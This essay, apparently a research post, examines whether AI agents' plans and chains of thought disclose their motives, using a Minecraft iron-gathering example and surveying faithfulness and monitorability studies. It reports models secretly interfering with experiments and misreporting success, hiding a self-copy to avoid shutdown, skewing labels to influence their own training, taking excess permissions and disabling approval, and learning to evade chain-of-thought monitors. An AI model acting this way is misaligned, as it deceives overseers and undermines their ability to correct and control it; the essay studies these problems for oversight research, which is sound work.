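In October 2024, someone posting on X as @repligate described putting two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus, on a Minecraft server through MINDcraft. *AI trying to play Minecraft*, a forum post by Micael, reproduces the full account. If the players said they needed some gold, Sonnet would answer that it was "now focusing on objective to maximize gold acquisition". It criticized its own performance in a diary and changed its strategy when something failed. The players hardly ever saw it gathering, though they often fell into the holes it had dug. Sometimes it brought things back to a chest in their house,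 which it always entered and left by smashing the windows.

This is one person's uncontrolled anecdote, without logs, counts or repeated runs, about a model that is now two years old. The quotes from Sonnet don't mention holes or windows, but we can't tell from the account whether the diary did.

The players asked for "some" gold, and Sonnet turned this into a goal with no stopping point. Anyone who read its reply could have set a limit before the digging began. A limit wouldn't have protected the windows, though, because "put the gold in the chest" sounds sensible whatever route the agent takes to the chest.

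The tree house that an agent reportedly cut down for wood presents the same problem. Minecraft agents can collect blocks they have never looked at, so this one may not have known the house was there. In that case, even a completely honest plan could not have mentioned it.

### Five explanations for the same plan

Suppose an agent is asked to make one iron pickaxe and its plan includes "mine 64 iron". At least five things could explain that line.

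| Case | What lies behind the plan | What a reader could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Stated motive | The agent wants a stockpile and writes that it does | The amount and the reason |
| Harm below the plan's level of detail | The iron will come from another player's mine, which the plan doesn't mention | That the plan names no source, but not the harm |
| Unrepresented habit | Training has left the model inclined to round iron up, and it never represents this as a goal | The amount, and the habit only by comparing many plans |
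| Substitute reason | The plan cites armour for teammates, but the agent would have mined 64 without them | The amount, and the false reason only by seeing what happens without the teammates |
| Withheld motive | The agent has decided to stockpile and leaves this out of the plan | The amount, and the motive only if it appears in other text the overseer can read |

An overseer can cap the iron in all five cases. The cap should be enough if the agent is gathering out of habit, but an agent that is withholding a motive may look for another way to get the iron.

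A habit and a withheld motive can produce the same plan, with a large number and no explanation. Asking the agent why it wants 64 may make things worse. A model that rounds up out of habit has no stored reason to report, but it can easily write a plausible one, such as armour. The overseer would then have a false reason for a choice that had none, even though the model did not intend to mislead anyone.

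### Whether models admit to a planted hint

To find out whether a stated reason is the real one, researchers need to know the real one independently, so they usually plant it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) did this. According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the study used sets of similar questions that differed in some biasing feature, which changed the models' answers but wasn't mentioned in their written reasoning. The study tested models that were prompted to reason in text, before developers began training models to reason at length, so its results are now mainly of historical interest.

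Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models in 2025, with six kinds of hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on twelve open models, with hints of the same six kinds. Young's version works as follows:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question with no hint.
2. It answers the question again with a hint pointing to a randomly chosen wrong answer. One hint attributes that answer to a Stanford professor, and another claims that it comes from unauthorized access to the answer key.
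3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint counts as having influenced it.
4. Another language model reads the reasoning and judges whether it acknowledges depending on the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influences on a model's answer that its reasoning acknowledges. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. So in most cases where a hint changed the answer, someone reading the reasoning would not have learned why.

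Young's rates are much higher. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and the models acknowledged them in 69.7% of those. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the developer may have updated the model. The choice of judge greatly affects the measured rate. A second method, which combined keyword rules with a panel of three models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%, and a rate of 98.9% for Qwen3.5-27B, compared with 68.3% from the main judge. A single faithfulness rate therefore depends on the test about as much as on the model.

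Another comparison in the same study is more useful to someone who reads plans. Young searched for hint-related words, such as "professor", in the reasoning and separately in the answer a user would see. The table shows eight of the twelve models.

| Model | Acknowledged in reasoning, according to the judge | Keyword in reasoning | Keyword in visible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
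| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

Across all twelve models, the keywords appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the answers. Young concludes that models recognize the influence of the hints and suppress it in their answers. Part of the gap could instead arise because the prompt asked the models to select an answer, not to explain what had influenced them. Either way, a written plan is closer to the visible answer than to the reasoning, so an overseer who sees only the plan should expect to miss many influences that the model wrote down in its reasoning.

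Acknowledgment rates also varied with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the influences that came from a supposedly stolen answer key and 53.9% of those from the professor. The lowest rate, 35.5%, was for a false claim that the model itself had given the hinted answer in an earlier conversation. If this pattern carries over to gathering, an agent might be fairly likely to mention that it is taking iron from a forbidden chest, and much less likely to mention that it is collecting 64 because its notes show that it collected 64 last time. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Extra iron is usually helpful, so it would be easy to leave unmentioned.

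Comparisons between generations of models are somewhat encouraging. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than ordinary models do. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet led its predecessor by 43.8 percentage points on hints from an unethical source. In 67–76% of cases in the same paper, the model kept its correct answer despite a misleading hint, and many models failed to mention the hint in those cases too. Tests that count only changed answers leave out these omissions, which are harder to interpret because a hint that changed nothing may not have been worth mentioning.

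### Influences that take reasoning to use

A hint such as a professor's opinion is so simple that a model can act on it without writing anything down. METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, objected that such hints are a poor stand-in for the schemes that overseers worry about most. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) describes a test with harder hints.

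METR gave three models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B) mathematics problems they had failed in all ten previous attempts, along with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers, which are hard to guess, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. This fixed a weakness in Anthropic's earlier multiple-choice tests, where a model could switch to the correct answer without using the clue. When METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on one set of multiple-choice questions without clues, the second run correctly answered 16 of the 52 questions that the first had got wrong. If the second run had included correct clues, those 16 answers could have been mistaken for cases where the model used a clue without admitting it.

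Some of the 131 clues gave the answer outright, while others had to be worked out, for example by counting the characters in a line of Latin and adding 4,002. METR asked each model to decode the clues immediately, without writing any reasoning, and classed a clue as requiring reasoning if the model had at most a 1% chance of getting it right that way. In 21,272 runs with clues that required reasoning, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

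This result depends on a relaxed standard of faithfulness. Suppose a clue reads "7 + 8 * 2" and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and now wonders what 16 plus 7 is. METR counts this reasoning as faithful because the steps are visible, even though the model made up the dream. Under a strict standard, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even when the clues were complex. An agent that meets only the relaxed standard might write "24 for one suit, 24 for another, 16 left over" and describe the whole amount as spares for a pickaxe. A reader could tell that the agent was planning armour, but would be wrong to believe its stated reason.

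METR also tested whether a reader could detect the use of a clue without knowing that there was one. It used OpenAI's o3 model as the detector and gave it the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. The detector caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of the runs that didn't. It still caught about 99% when the clue was so simple that the model being tested could use it without reasoning, and often didn't mention it. When a model reaches the answer to a very hard problem without solving it, its written reasoning looks odd whether or not it mentions the clue.

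Those rates would still produce many false alarms if hoarding were rare. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 gathering plans come from agents that intend to hoard. A detector with those rates would catch 99 of them and also flag about 376 harmless plans, so only about one alarm in five would be real. That is accurate enough to choose which plans a person should review, but not to stop agents automatically.

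The experiment also made detection easier than normal. Models often ignored the clues, so METR had to tell them forcefully to use the clues, which may have made the models mention them more. The runs with no clue used easier problems and different prompts, and the detector may have picked up on those differences. METR expects that simple influences, such as a bias about an applicant's background when reviewing a résumé, may leave no trace in the reasoning. Taking one extra stack of iron is closer to the résumé example than to the Latin one, so an agent's plan may not show the real reason for it.

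METR suggests making misbehaviour harder, so that a model has to reason in writing to carry it out. A model may be able to lie in a single answer without any reasoning, but if an overseer questions two copies separately, both have to tell the same lie. An overseer could ask each copy, "why 64 iron?" Different answers would be a reason to look more closely, but matching answers would be weaker evidence, because copies of the same model may well come up with the same plausible excuse independently.

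### Scoring what a reader can predict

A hint test checks whether the model acknowledged one particular influence. OpenAI's monitorability evaluations, which Guan and colleagues published in December 2025, measure more broadly what another language model, the monitor, can work out from the reasoning. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) ran six of these evaluations on twelve models for *The First Few Tokens Matter*, which also explains the three types of evaluation.

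Intervention evaluations change something in the prompt and test whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the result. In one, information from a stored memory about the user can sway the model's advice. In another, the instructions give the model an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. Process evaluations test whether the reasoning shows the steps a task requires, such as using the theorems needed for a physics problem. Outcome-property evaluations have the monitor predict something about the final response before seeing it. For example, a model receives a question about a missing chart, and the monitor predicts whether the model will point out that the chart is missing or answer as though it had seen it.

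All three types of evaluation could be applied to gathering. An outcome-property evaluation could test whether a monitor can predict which agents will finish a pickaxe task with more than ten ingots. A process evaluation could check whether the reasoning includes the recipe steps that determine how much iron the task needs. An intervention evaluation could add a line to the prompt about a neighbour who pays well for iron, then check whether the reasoning reveals the line's effect.

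Scoring the last of these takes some care, because some agents would mine too much iron even without the neighbour. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a way to allow for this, by first working out the smallest share of the affected results that the change must have caused. For gathering, this would be

minimum share = (rate with the line − rate without it) / rate with the line.

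If 40% of agents overmine when the prompt includes the line about the neighbour and 10% do without it, the line must account for at least 30/40, or 75%, of the overmining in the first group. A good monitor should therefore attribute at least three-quarters of those overmining runs to the neighbour, but it shouldn't be penalized for not attributing all of them.

A monitor could also do well just by raising the alarm every time, so the scores have to penalize false alarms. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses a measure from OpenAI's evaluations that multiplies two rates:

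score = sensitivity × specificity,

where sensitivity is the share of real cases that the monitor flags and specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. A monitor that flags every plan scores 1 × 0 = 0. One that catches 90% of hoarding plans and wrongly flags 20% of the rest scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. By this measure, METR's detector would score about 0.96.

In OpenAI's tests, monitors did far better when they could read the model's reasoning, but later work shows that results vary greatly by task. Van Deventer and colleagues found that most models scored near the maximum on the stored-memory and physics evaluations, and near the minimum on one in which a suggestion encouraged the model to make a wrong moral judgement. The high stored-memory scores are encouraging because that evaluation is the most like a gathering agent that acts on its notes. But the same kind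 of test gave almost opposite results for two different influences, so neither result safely predicts how models would score when gathering iron.

Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, adapted the evaluations for a Google model that drafts a block of text and repeatedly revises all of it, instead of writing one token at a time. They had expected that it might be less transparent, since part of what passes between revisions is not text. But its reasoning was about as easy to monitor as that of Gemma 4, the conventional model it is based on. They warn that this may not be true of future models with different designs or training.

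### Motives in the reasoning but not in the report

Researchers supplied the influence in these tests, but *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, put models in simulated workplaces where they might act on their own objections or aims. In one simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was running experiments for an AI laboratory and had ethical objections to one of them. It secretly interfered with the experiment, then reported a routine success to the team. In its reasoning, it explained why it preferred a subtle intervention to an open one, and later considered whether to mention what it had done. It admitted the interference only when the project lead asked specific questions about whether anything had changed.

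The agent stated its motive plainly in its reasoning, so someone reading that as it appeared would have known the motive before the agent acted. The agent left the motive out of its report. This is a clear case of a withheld motive, and it shows that "withheld" has to be relative to a particular text.

Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11 of those. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorized action in one of its 20 runs. The other ten models hid nothing in 200 runs, although most of them sometimes interfered and told the team. Lynch and colleagues counted how often the agents disclosed their actions, but not how often the reasoning disclosed the motive. Their examples can't show how often it did, because they looked for transcripts with compelling evidence of misbehaviour, and a transcript is more likely to meet that standard if the model writes down its motive. They also quote a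 summary of the reasoning provided by the developer, not the original text.

The scenario closest to excessive resource gathering involves an agent about to be shut down. Gemini 3.1 Pro copied its own memory without permission, and when the operator told it to remove the copy, it secretly kept another. In its reasoning, the model wrote that it wanted to continue and that it would not disclose the second copy. Lynch and colleagues do not report how often this behaviour occurred.

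In another of their simulations, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder send investors a misleading notice and remove a suspicious payment from a file, without ever writing that this might be fraud. Between these two steps, it read a lawyer's instruction not to send anything until she had approved the figure. In a separate run of the same scenario, it recognized the problem and refused. A reader of the first run can't tell whether the model missed the fraud or noticed it without writing it down. A gathering agent would leave the same doubt if it read a sign with the owner's name on a mine and then took iron from it.

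Lynch and colleagues did test one motive by changing it. They asked models to label transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the prompt warned that developers would use transcripts with that label to train future models not to refuse. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of its attempts. When the prompt made "compliant" the label that would discourage refusals, the rate fell to 3.3%, though the transcripts and correct answers were the same. Much of the reasoning had mentioned the effect on training as a concern, and the reversal confirmed that this concern was affecting the labels. Other companies' models gave far fewer wrong labels, but the researchers had chosen refusals based on values that Claude models tend to defend.

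In a longer version of the task, an agent gave what looks like a substitute reason. Ten Claude Opus 4.6 agents each did a full audit of another model, wrote a report and then assigned a label. All ten gave the wrong label under the first warning, and none did under the reversed one. In one report, the agent accurately described the refusal but justified the label "compliant" on the grounds that the model had followed an instruction to pause and check with a researcher. This argument is reasonable, and without comparing the results under the two warnings, a reader would have had no reason to suspect that the effect on training mattered.

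An overseer can test the armour plan the same way, by running the task again without the teammates and checking whether the agent still plans to mine 64 iron. Each version needs several runs because agents don't write the same plan every time, and the method works only where the overseer can repeat the task.

### Whether a model could keep the motive out of its reasoning too

The Gemini runs would have been much harder to interpret if the model had left its motive out of the reasoning as well. Some evidence suggests that current models are bad at this. Expert testers spent 119 hours writing prompts to make METR's three models disguise their use of clues. They partly succeeded with easy clues but not with hard ones, and the attempts made the reasoning so strange that the detector still flagged it. METR cautions that prompting may not have shown everything the models could do. Training can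 also teach a model to leave things out, which a test based on prompts would not reveal.

Other researchers have tested how well models can control their reasoning text by instructing them, for example, to avoid a certain word or write in capitals. Models often fail, which has reassured people who rely on reading the reasoning. Van Deventer and colleagues found that these failures are less reassuring than they seem. Two of the models they studied begin almost every chain of thought with "Okay", even when the instructions rule it out, and many of their failures start with that first word. An agent that fails in this way might still be able to leave a stockpile out of its later reasoning.

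Their comparison of twelve models suggests that omission deserves separate attention. On the physics evaluation, models that were better at omitting a specified word tended to have less informative reasoning (rank correlation −0.55), while those better at adding things or changing the style tended to have more informative reasoning. Because there were so few models, Van Deventer and colleagues treat these patterns as descriptive, not causal. Omitting a word is also very different from concealing an aim.

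### Which of the five cases the experiments cover

Research covers substitute reasons best. Hint tests compare what a model wrote with an influence known to the researchers, and they show that models often don't acknowledge what changed their answers. These tests can't always distinguish a substitute reason from a withheld motive, because both leave the hint unmentioned. The models' keyword rates suggest that much of what their answers omit appears in their reasoning.

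Lynch and colleagues give detailed examples of stated and withheld motives and count covert actions, but they don't report how often a reader of the reasoning would have learned the motive. Their study would miss a motive that a model withheld from all of its text, unless the model's actions revealed it.

None of the experiments tests for harm that a plan is too coarse to show. The hints were in the prompt, so the models had the relevant information, whereas the agent at the tree house may not have known there was a house. A suitable test would vary how much the agent could see and how detailed its plan had to be, then count how often a reader spotted the damage in advance.

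Unrepresented habits are also largely untested. In the nearest evidence, Bürger and colleagues found that a patient's sex influenced models' diagnoses but was rarely mentioned, since the models had learned those associations in training. The researchers could measure this influence by changing a detail in the prompt. If a model has learned to prefer iron regardless of its instructions, there may be no such detail to change, and an overseer would have to look for the preference in the amounts the agent plans to gather across many tasks and materials.

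## Whether plans stay informative when the planner is trained

Voyager exchanged text with GPT-4, and playing Minecraft did not change the model. DEPS and Ghost in the Minecraft also used fixed planners. If a fixed planner's text is a good guide to what the agent gathers today, it will probably still be one next month.

These systems still selected some text for success, although no reward changed how the model wrote. Ghost in the Minecraft keeps the lists of actions that worked, Voyager stores only the programs that pass its critic, and both reuse the saved text in later prompts.

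A developer can instead train the planner on the results of its own gathering. The model writes a plan, the executor carries it out, a program scores the outcome, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring text more likely. This should produce a better gatherer, but it also puts the plan under optimization pressure, meaning any training or selection that favours some plan texts over others for the reward or approval they bring. Such pressure is one reason Korbak and colleagues warned that readable reasoning is fragile.

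### Penalizing plans to hoard

Suppose a developer notices that some plans mention stockpiling iron and subtracts 8 points whenever a monitor finds such a plan. Hoarding still earns more than modest gathering because spare iron helps with later tasks.

| What the agent does | Reward for the result | Penalty for the plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathers modestly | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Hoards, with an open plan | 10 | 8 | 2 |
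| Hoards, with a bland plan | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The developer wanted modest gathering, but training favours hoarding with a bland plan. A common form of reinforcement learning samples several attempts at a task and compares each with the group's average. If the group contains one attempt of each kind, the average is 6. Training makes the open hoarder's text less likely because it scores 4 points below average, and the bland hoarder's text more likely because it scores 4 points above. The modest gatherer scores exactly 6, so its text is neither encouraged nor discouraged. Later, when bland hoarding is more common, a group might contain two bland hoarders and one attempt of each other kind. The average is then 7, so training starts to discourage modest gathering as well.

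Some plans will be vague by chance, and if those plans score well, training will make vague plans more common, even if the model has no wish to deceive.

A better monitor could change the result. If it catches a share d of the bland plans, hoarding with a bland plan earns 10 − 8d on average, which is more than 6 only while d is below one half. Raising the penalty to 80 lowers that threshold to 5%. But d changes during training, because training also favours whichever bland plans the monitor misses. The monitor has to be good enough for the plans the model writes at the end of training, but the developer can only test it on the plans written so far.

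The conflict disappears if hoarding earns no extra reward. If both agents receive 6 for the result, one that hoards but writes a bland plan does no better than one that gathers modestly, and slightly worse if the extra mining wastes time. A developer could do this by using the game's inventory records to count iron towards the reward only up to the requirement plus a margin. This would remove the need to grade the plan, but someone would still have to work out the requirement.

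Another option is to drop the penalty and leave hoarding profitable. Hoarding then earns 10 whether the plan states it openly or describes it blandly, so training encourages hoarding but doesn't favour hiding it. The developer may end up with an agent that hoards and says so in its plans, which is bad, but anyone who reads them can see that the reward needs fixing.

### Training against a monitor

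Researchers have seen this effect in the reasoning of language models. The best-known demonstration is *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, March 2025). *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it as finding that a model trained directly against a monitor of its reasoning can keep misbehaving while making the misbehaviour less legible.

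Anwar and colleagues produced a model of this kind for their experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on programming problems, rewarding it for passing the tests it was shown and for avoiding detection by a monitor that read its chain of thought. They used a second set of tests, hidden from the model, to check whether its programs worked. They then selected a version that often failed the hidden tests and concealed this in its reasoning.

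That version passed only the visible tests in 86.3% of its attempts and solved the problem properly in 11.2%. The monitor flagged 1.4% of the false solutions and 2.9% of the others, so a flag was, if anything, weak evidence that the program was sound. The researchers deliberately looked for a bad case, so these figures show how uninformative reasoning can become under this pressure, not what is typical.

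### Pressure that reaches the reasoning indirectly

A developer who knows about this result might decide never to reward or penalize the reasoning. That removes the most direct pressure on the text, but training can still change it in other ways.

Training an agent on its answers can also make its written reasoning less informative, because the same network produces both. When an answer earns a high reward, standard reinforcement learning makes all the text that led to it more likely, including reasoning that nobody graded. Suppose a developer penalizes an agent's chat messages for mentioning a stockpile. An agent that has just reasoned openly about a stockpile is more likely to mention it in its next message and be penalized, so training makes open reasoning rarer. Drori and colleagues described this effect in 2025 in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*. A 2026 study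 by Hadida and colleagues found that concealment learned from training on outputs can carry over to tasks not used in training.

Rewarding short reasoning can also remove information an overseer needs. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B to answer science questions more briefly and had another model rate from 0 to 4 whether its reasoning was understandable and included every step needed to reach the answer. The rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after 200 training steps. This loss is modest, but its effect on oversight depends on which steps are missing. An agent could easily leave "a pickaxe takes 3 ingots" out of a gathering plan, and without that line an overseer may not notice that "mine 64 iron" is excessive.

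### Accidental grading

Developers who intend to leave the reasoning ungraded have sometimes graded it by mistake. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (May 2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had graded the chain of thought (CoT) while training several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini, but not GPT-5.5. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI still expects that enough pressure from grading would degrade the reasoning, and it kept its policy of trying not to grade it.

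Before publication, OpenAI shared an early draft of this analysis with Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organization, and changed it to address the most important criticisms, according to Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

Anthropic has had similar accidents. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the company reported that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed far fewer of Opus 4.6's training runs. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after finding the earlier error.

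The 8% figure measures the reasoning's exposure to reward programs, not its effect on the rewards. A program that only compares the final answer with a known solution would ignore any reasoning it received, while a language model grading the whole response might mark it down for an objectionable thought. The figure does show that a developer can sincerely believe "we don't train on the reasoning" and be wrong, because whether that is true depends on the software as well as the policy.

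### Rewards that pay for the wrong thing

A faulty reward for the result can also make the plan uninformative, even when nobody grades the plan, deliberately or by accident. Yan and Hewitt tested this in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) with three open models (GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano). They trained two versions of each model on each of three tasks. The control version was rewarded for doing the stated task, and the other was rewarded for doing something else. Both saw the same prompts, and neither was rewarded for its reasoning.

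A monitor then read each chain of thought and the stated task, and judged whether the model was pursuing some other aim. The monitor's score, from 0 to 1, combines sensitivity and specificity in the same way as OpenAI's evaluations, and adjusts for hacks that the control version also produced.

| Stated task | What the faulty reward paid for | Runs that did this after training | Monitor's score |
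|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% | 0.08–0.31 |
| Score two equally good answers | Preferring the one from Google's Gemini | 93–100% | 0.01–0.04 |
| Write a correct program | Passing some tests but not all | 59–67% | 0.00–0.27 |

On average, the monitor flagged only 18% of the hacking runs. In the word-limit task, a model could reason about keeping its answer short and then write three times the limit. In the programming task, some models' reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A stronger monitor helped a little in those two tasks, but not with the biased scores, because the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written an answer.

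The same could happen to a gathering agent. Suppose a developer asks for one iron pickaxe but rewards the agent for the total value of its final inventory. The agent learns to mine more, although its prompt is still for one pickaxe. It may keep writing "I need 3 iron" in its plans, because that is the usual reasoning for making a pickaxe, and then collect 30.

This counts against the idea that an agent will hoard openly if its plan isn't penalized. Dropping the penalty removes the pressure to hide a stockpile, but the agent still gains nothing by mentioning one. Yan and Hewitt suggest that models mostly reason about what the prompt asks for but still learn to do whatever earns the reward.

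Their faulty rewards contradicted the task outright, which a developer would probably notice. But the problem doesn't seem to depend on the contradiction. When they removed the word limit from the prompt and kept rewarding long answers, the monitor's average score was 0.19, compared with 0.21 before. A more serious limitation is that these hacks were easy. Writing too much or favouring one company takes no reasoning, and neither does mining an extra stack, so the experiment is much weaker evidence about a hoarding project that needs a long written plan.

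Yan and Hewitt also tried to make the models state what the reward was paying for. Their method, reward description training, works as follows:

1. During the original training, they save answers to 50 extra questions every ten steps, along with the rewards.
2. A language model looks at the five questions whose rewards varied most and writes eight guesses about what the reward favours.
3. They keep the guess that most improves an untrained model's reward when they add it to the prompt.
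4. They train the model again from the start. Half of the attempts include the guess in the prompt, and the model then learns from all of them as if the prompt had never contained it.

After this, the monitor caught 85% of the runs it should have flagged, up from 18%. In the programming task, for example, a model would write that it needed to produce a buggy solution. False alarms also increased, most of all for the control models that scored answers.

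The retrained models still hacked in 79% of runs on average, so the method makes misbehaviour easier to see but does little to stop it. Its guesses about what earns high reward may be more useful to a developer than the retrained model. One correct guess was that high rewards went to answers of more than 1,351 words. A developer who read "high reward goes to runs that end with the most iron" could correct the reward before training the agent further.

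### Why a visible plan is more exposed

A developer can decide not to grade a model's private reasoning, but it is hard to avoid grading a plan that users can see. In the essay *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explains that training a model on results without supervising its reasoning gives it no direct incentive to hide misaligned aims there. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to protect that reasoning from supervision in the long run.

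A written plan has no such protection, because it's output meant for a user or teammate to read, and developers train outputs to be clear, polite and welcome. Pachocki says that even private reasoning is losing some of its protection, since models now mix it with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of these exchanges. A planner that talks to its teammates during a task is one example.

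Approval can have the same effect as a penalty. Suppose a hoarding plan earns a reward of 10 if approved and nothing if vetoed, and overseers approve 30% of the plans that say "mine 64 iron" but 90% of those that say "collect iron for the build". The open plan then earns 3 on average and the vague one earns 9, while modest gathering, which is always approved, earns 6. Training on these results would teach the agent to be vague, though nobody intended to punish candour. Training only on the approved runs would have the same problem, because vague plans would survive three times as often as open ones.

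A developer can check some of the claims in a visible plan, which is an advantage. The game records how much iron the agent mined, so a program could reward the agent for stating an amount in its plan and getting it right. A vague plan such as "Collect iron for the build" would then earn nothing for accuracy. This is reasonable to try, but the agent could state the right amount with a false reason, and the reward for accuracy has to outweigh whatever the agent gains by being vague. Anwar and colleagues cite a 2025 study of a related approach, in which MacDermott and colleagues rewarded models when a monitor judged their reasoning correctly and found only limited and inconsistent gains.

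### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides the clearest recent sign of declining monitorability in a leading model. It reports that Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, is substantially less monitorable than earlier models. The main comparison is with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI tested Astra under two sets of conditions. The ordinary tests used the evaluations by Guan and colleagues and did not encourage the model to hide anything. GPT-5.6 Sol acted as the monitor and saw the chain of thought alone, the actions and outputs alone, or everything. Monitors that saw the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on its predecessor for most lengths of text, even when they could also see the actions.

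Much of the loss came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter and more often empty, so they contained less evidence. When OpenAI compared reasoning of the same, longer length, the gap largely closed in several tests but not in two others. One of those two checked whether a patient's stated opinion had swayed the model's health advice. The opinion did shift the answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification, similar to the substitute reason in the armour plan.

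Monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better on Astra than on its predecessor. OpenAI attributes part of this to quirks of the tests, but in two of them Astra more often admitted in its final answers to using the information that had influenced it. So a model can become more candid in its visible text while its private reasoning becomes less informative. An overseer who reads only plans might have found Astra slightly easier to monitor than its predecessor.

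OpenAI also measured how well Astra can control its reasoning text. The test, CoT-Control, comes from a March 2026 paper and contains more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning. Earlier models often failed tests of this kind. The table compares chains of thought of similar length (750 to 1,250 tokens) because longer ones are harder to control.

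| Model | Share of instructions followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar jump, from 48% to 93%, in its own tests for the system card. This removes one reason to think Astra couldn't conceal an aim, though it doesn't show that it could.

The second set of conditions did push the model to avoid detection. When OpenAI instructed Astra to misbehave and hide it, the model often got past monitors that read only its reasoning. Merely telling Astra about such a monitor also made an attack it had been instructed to carry out harder to detect, but not when the monitor had a full record of its actions. In simulated sabotage, a specialized monitor with the full record missed almost nothing, though OpenAI's regular monitoring system sometimes gave a serious case too low a priority. The exception was deliberate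 underperformance on tests, which is hard to distinguish from an honest failure by looking at the model's actions. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch this reliably.

Hoarding is more like sabotage than underperformance in that it leaves evidence, because the agent has to keep the iron somewhere. If Astra's successors became still harder to read, a count of the agent's inventory and chests would be just as accurate, but an overseer would lose advance warning and the reason for the surplus.

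Astra failed to hide long reasoning. OpenAI gave it secret mathematics problems that it could solve only by working through them in text, and a monitor looking for unrelated mathematics always found the work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) therefore suggests that the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, an agent would probably struggle to hide its planning for a long diamond-mining project, but might be able to hide a decision to gather one extra stack of iron.

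However, the boundary between those two is moving. The AI Security Institute estimated how difficult a competition mathematics problem models can solve without written reasoning, measuring difficulty by how long the problem takes a person. Astra solved about half of the problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved about half of those that take 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. But if the estimate is even roughly right, a planner built on Astra could decide far more about its resource gathering before writing anything down than one built on GPT-5.6 Sol.

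OpenAI considers Astra harder to read than its predecessor but better behaved, and released it because of the better behavior. In a simulation of 54,218 tasks from OpenAI's own staff, monitors flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by its predecessor. In one of the 34, Astra took more access than the task needed. A user asked for an hourly helper to fix failing code checks, and Astra gave the helper every available permission on three connected systems and turned off the approval step. The lower count is encouraging, but Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor.

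### Architecture or training

By two days before the release, many researchers feared a different cause. The news site The Information had reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, explains that the model feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block several times without writing anything in between. If a block of ten layers runs four times, the model does forty layers' worth of computation before anyone can read the result.

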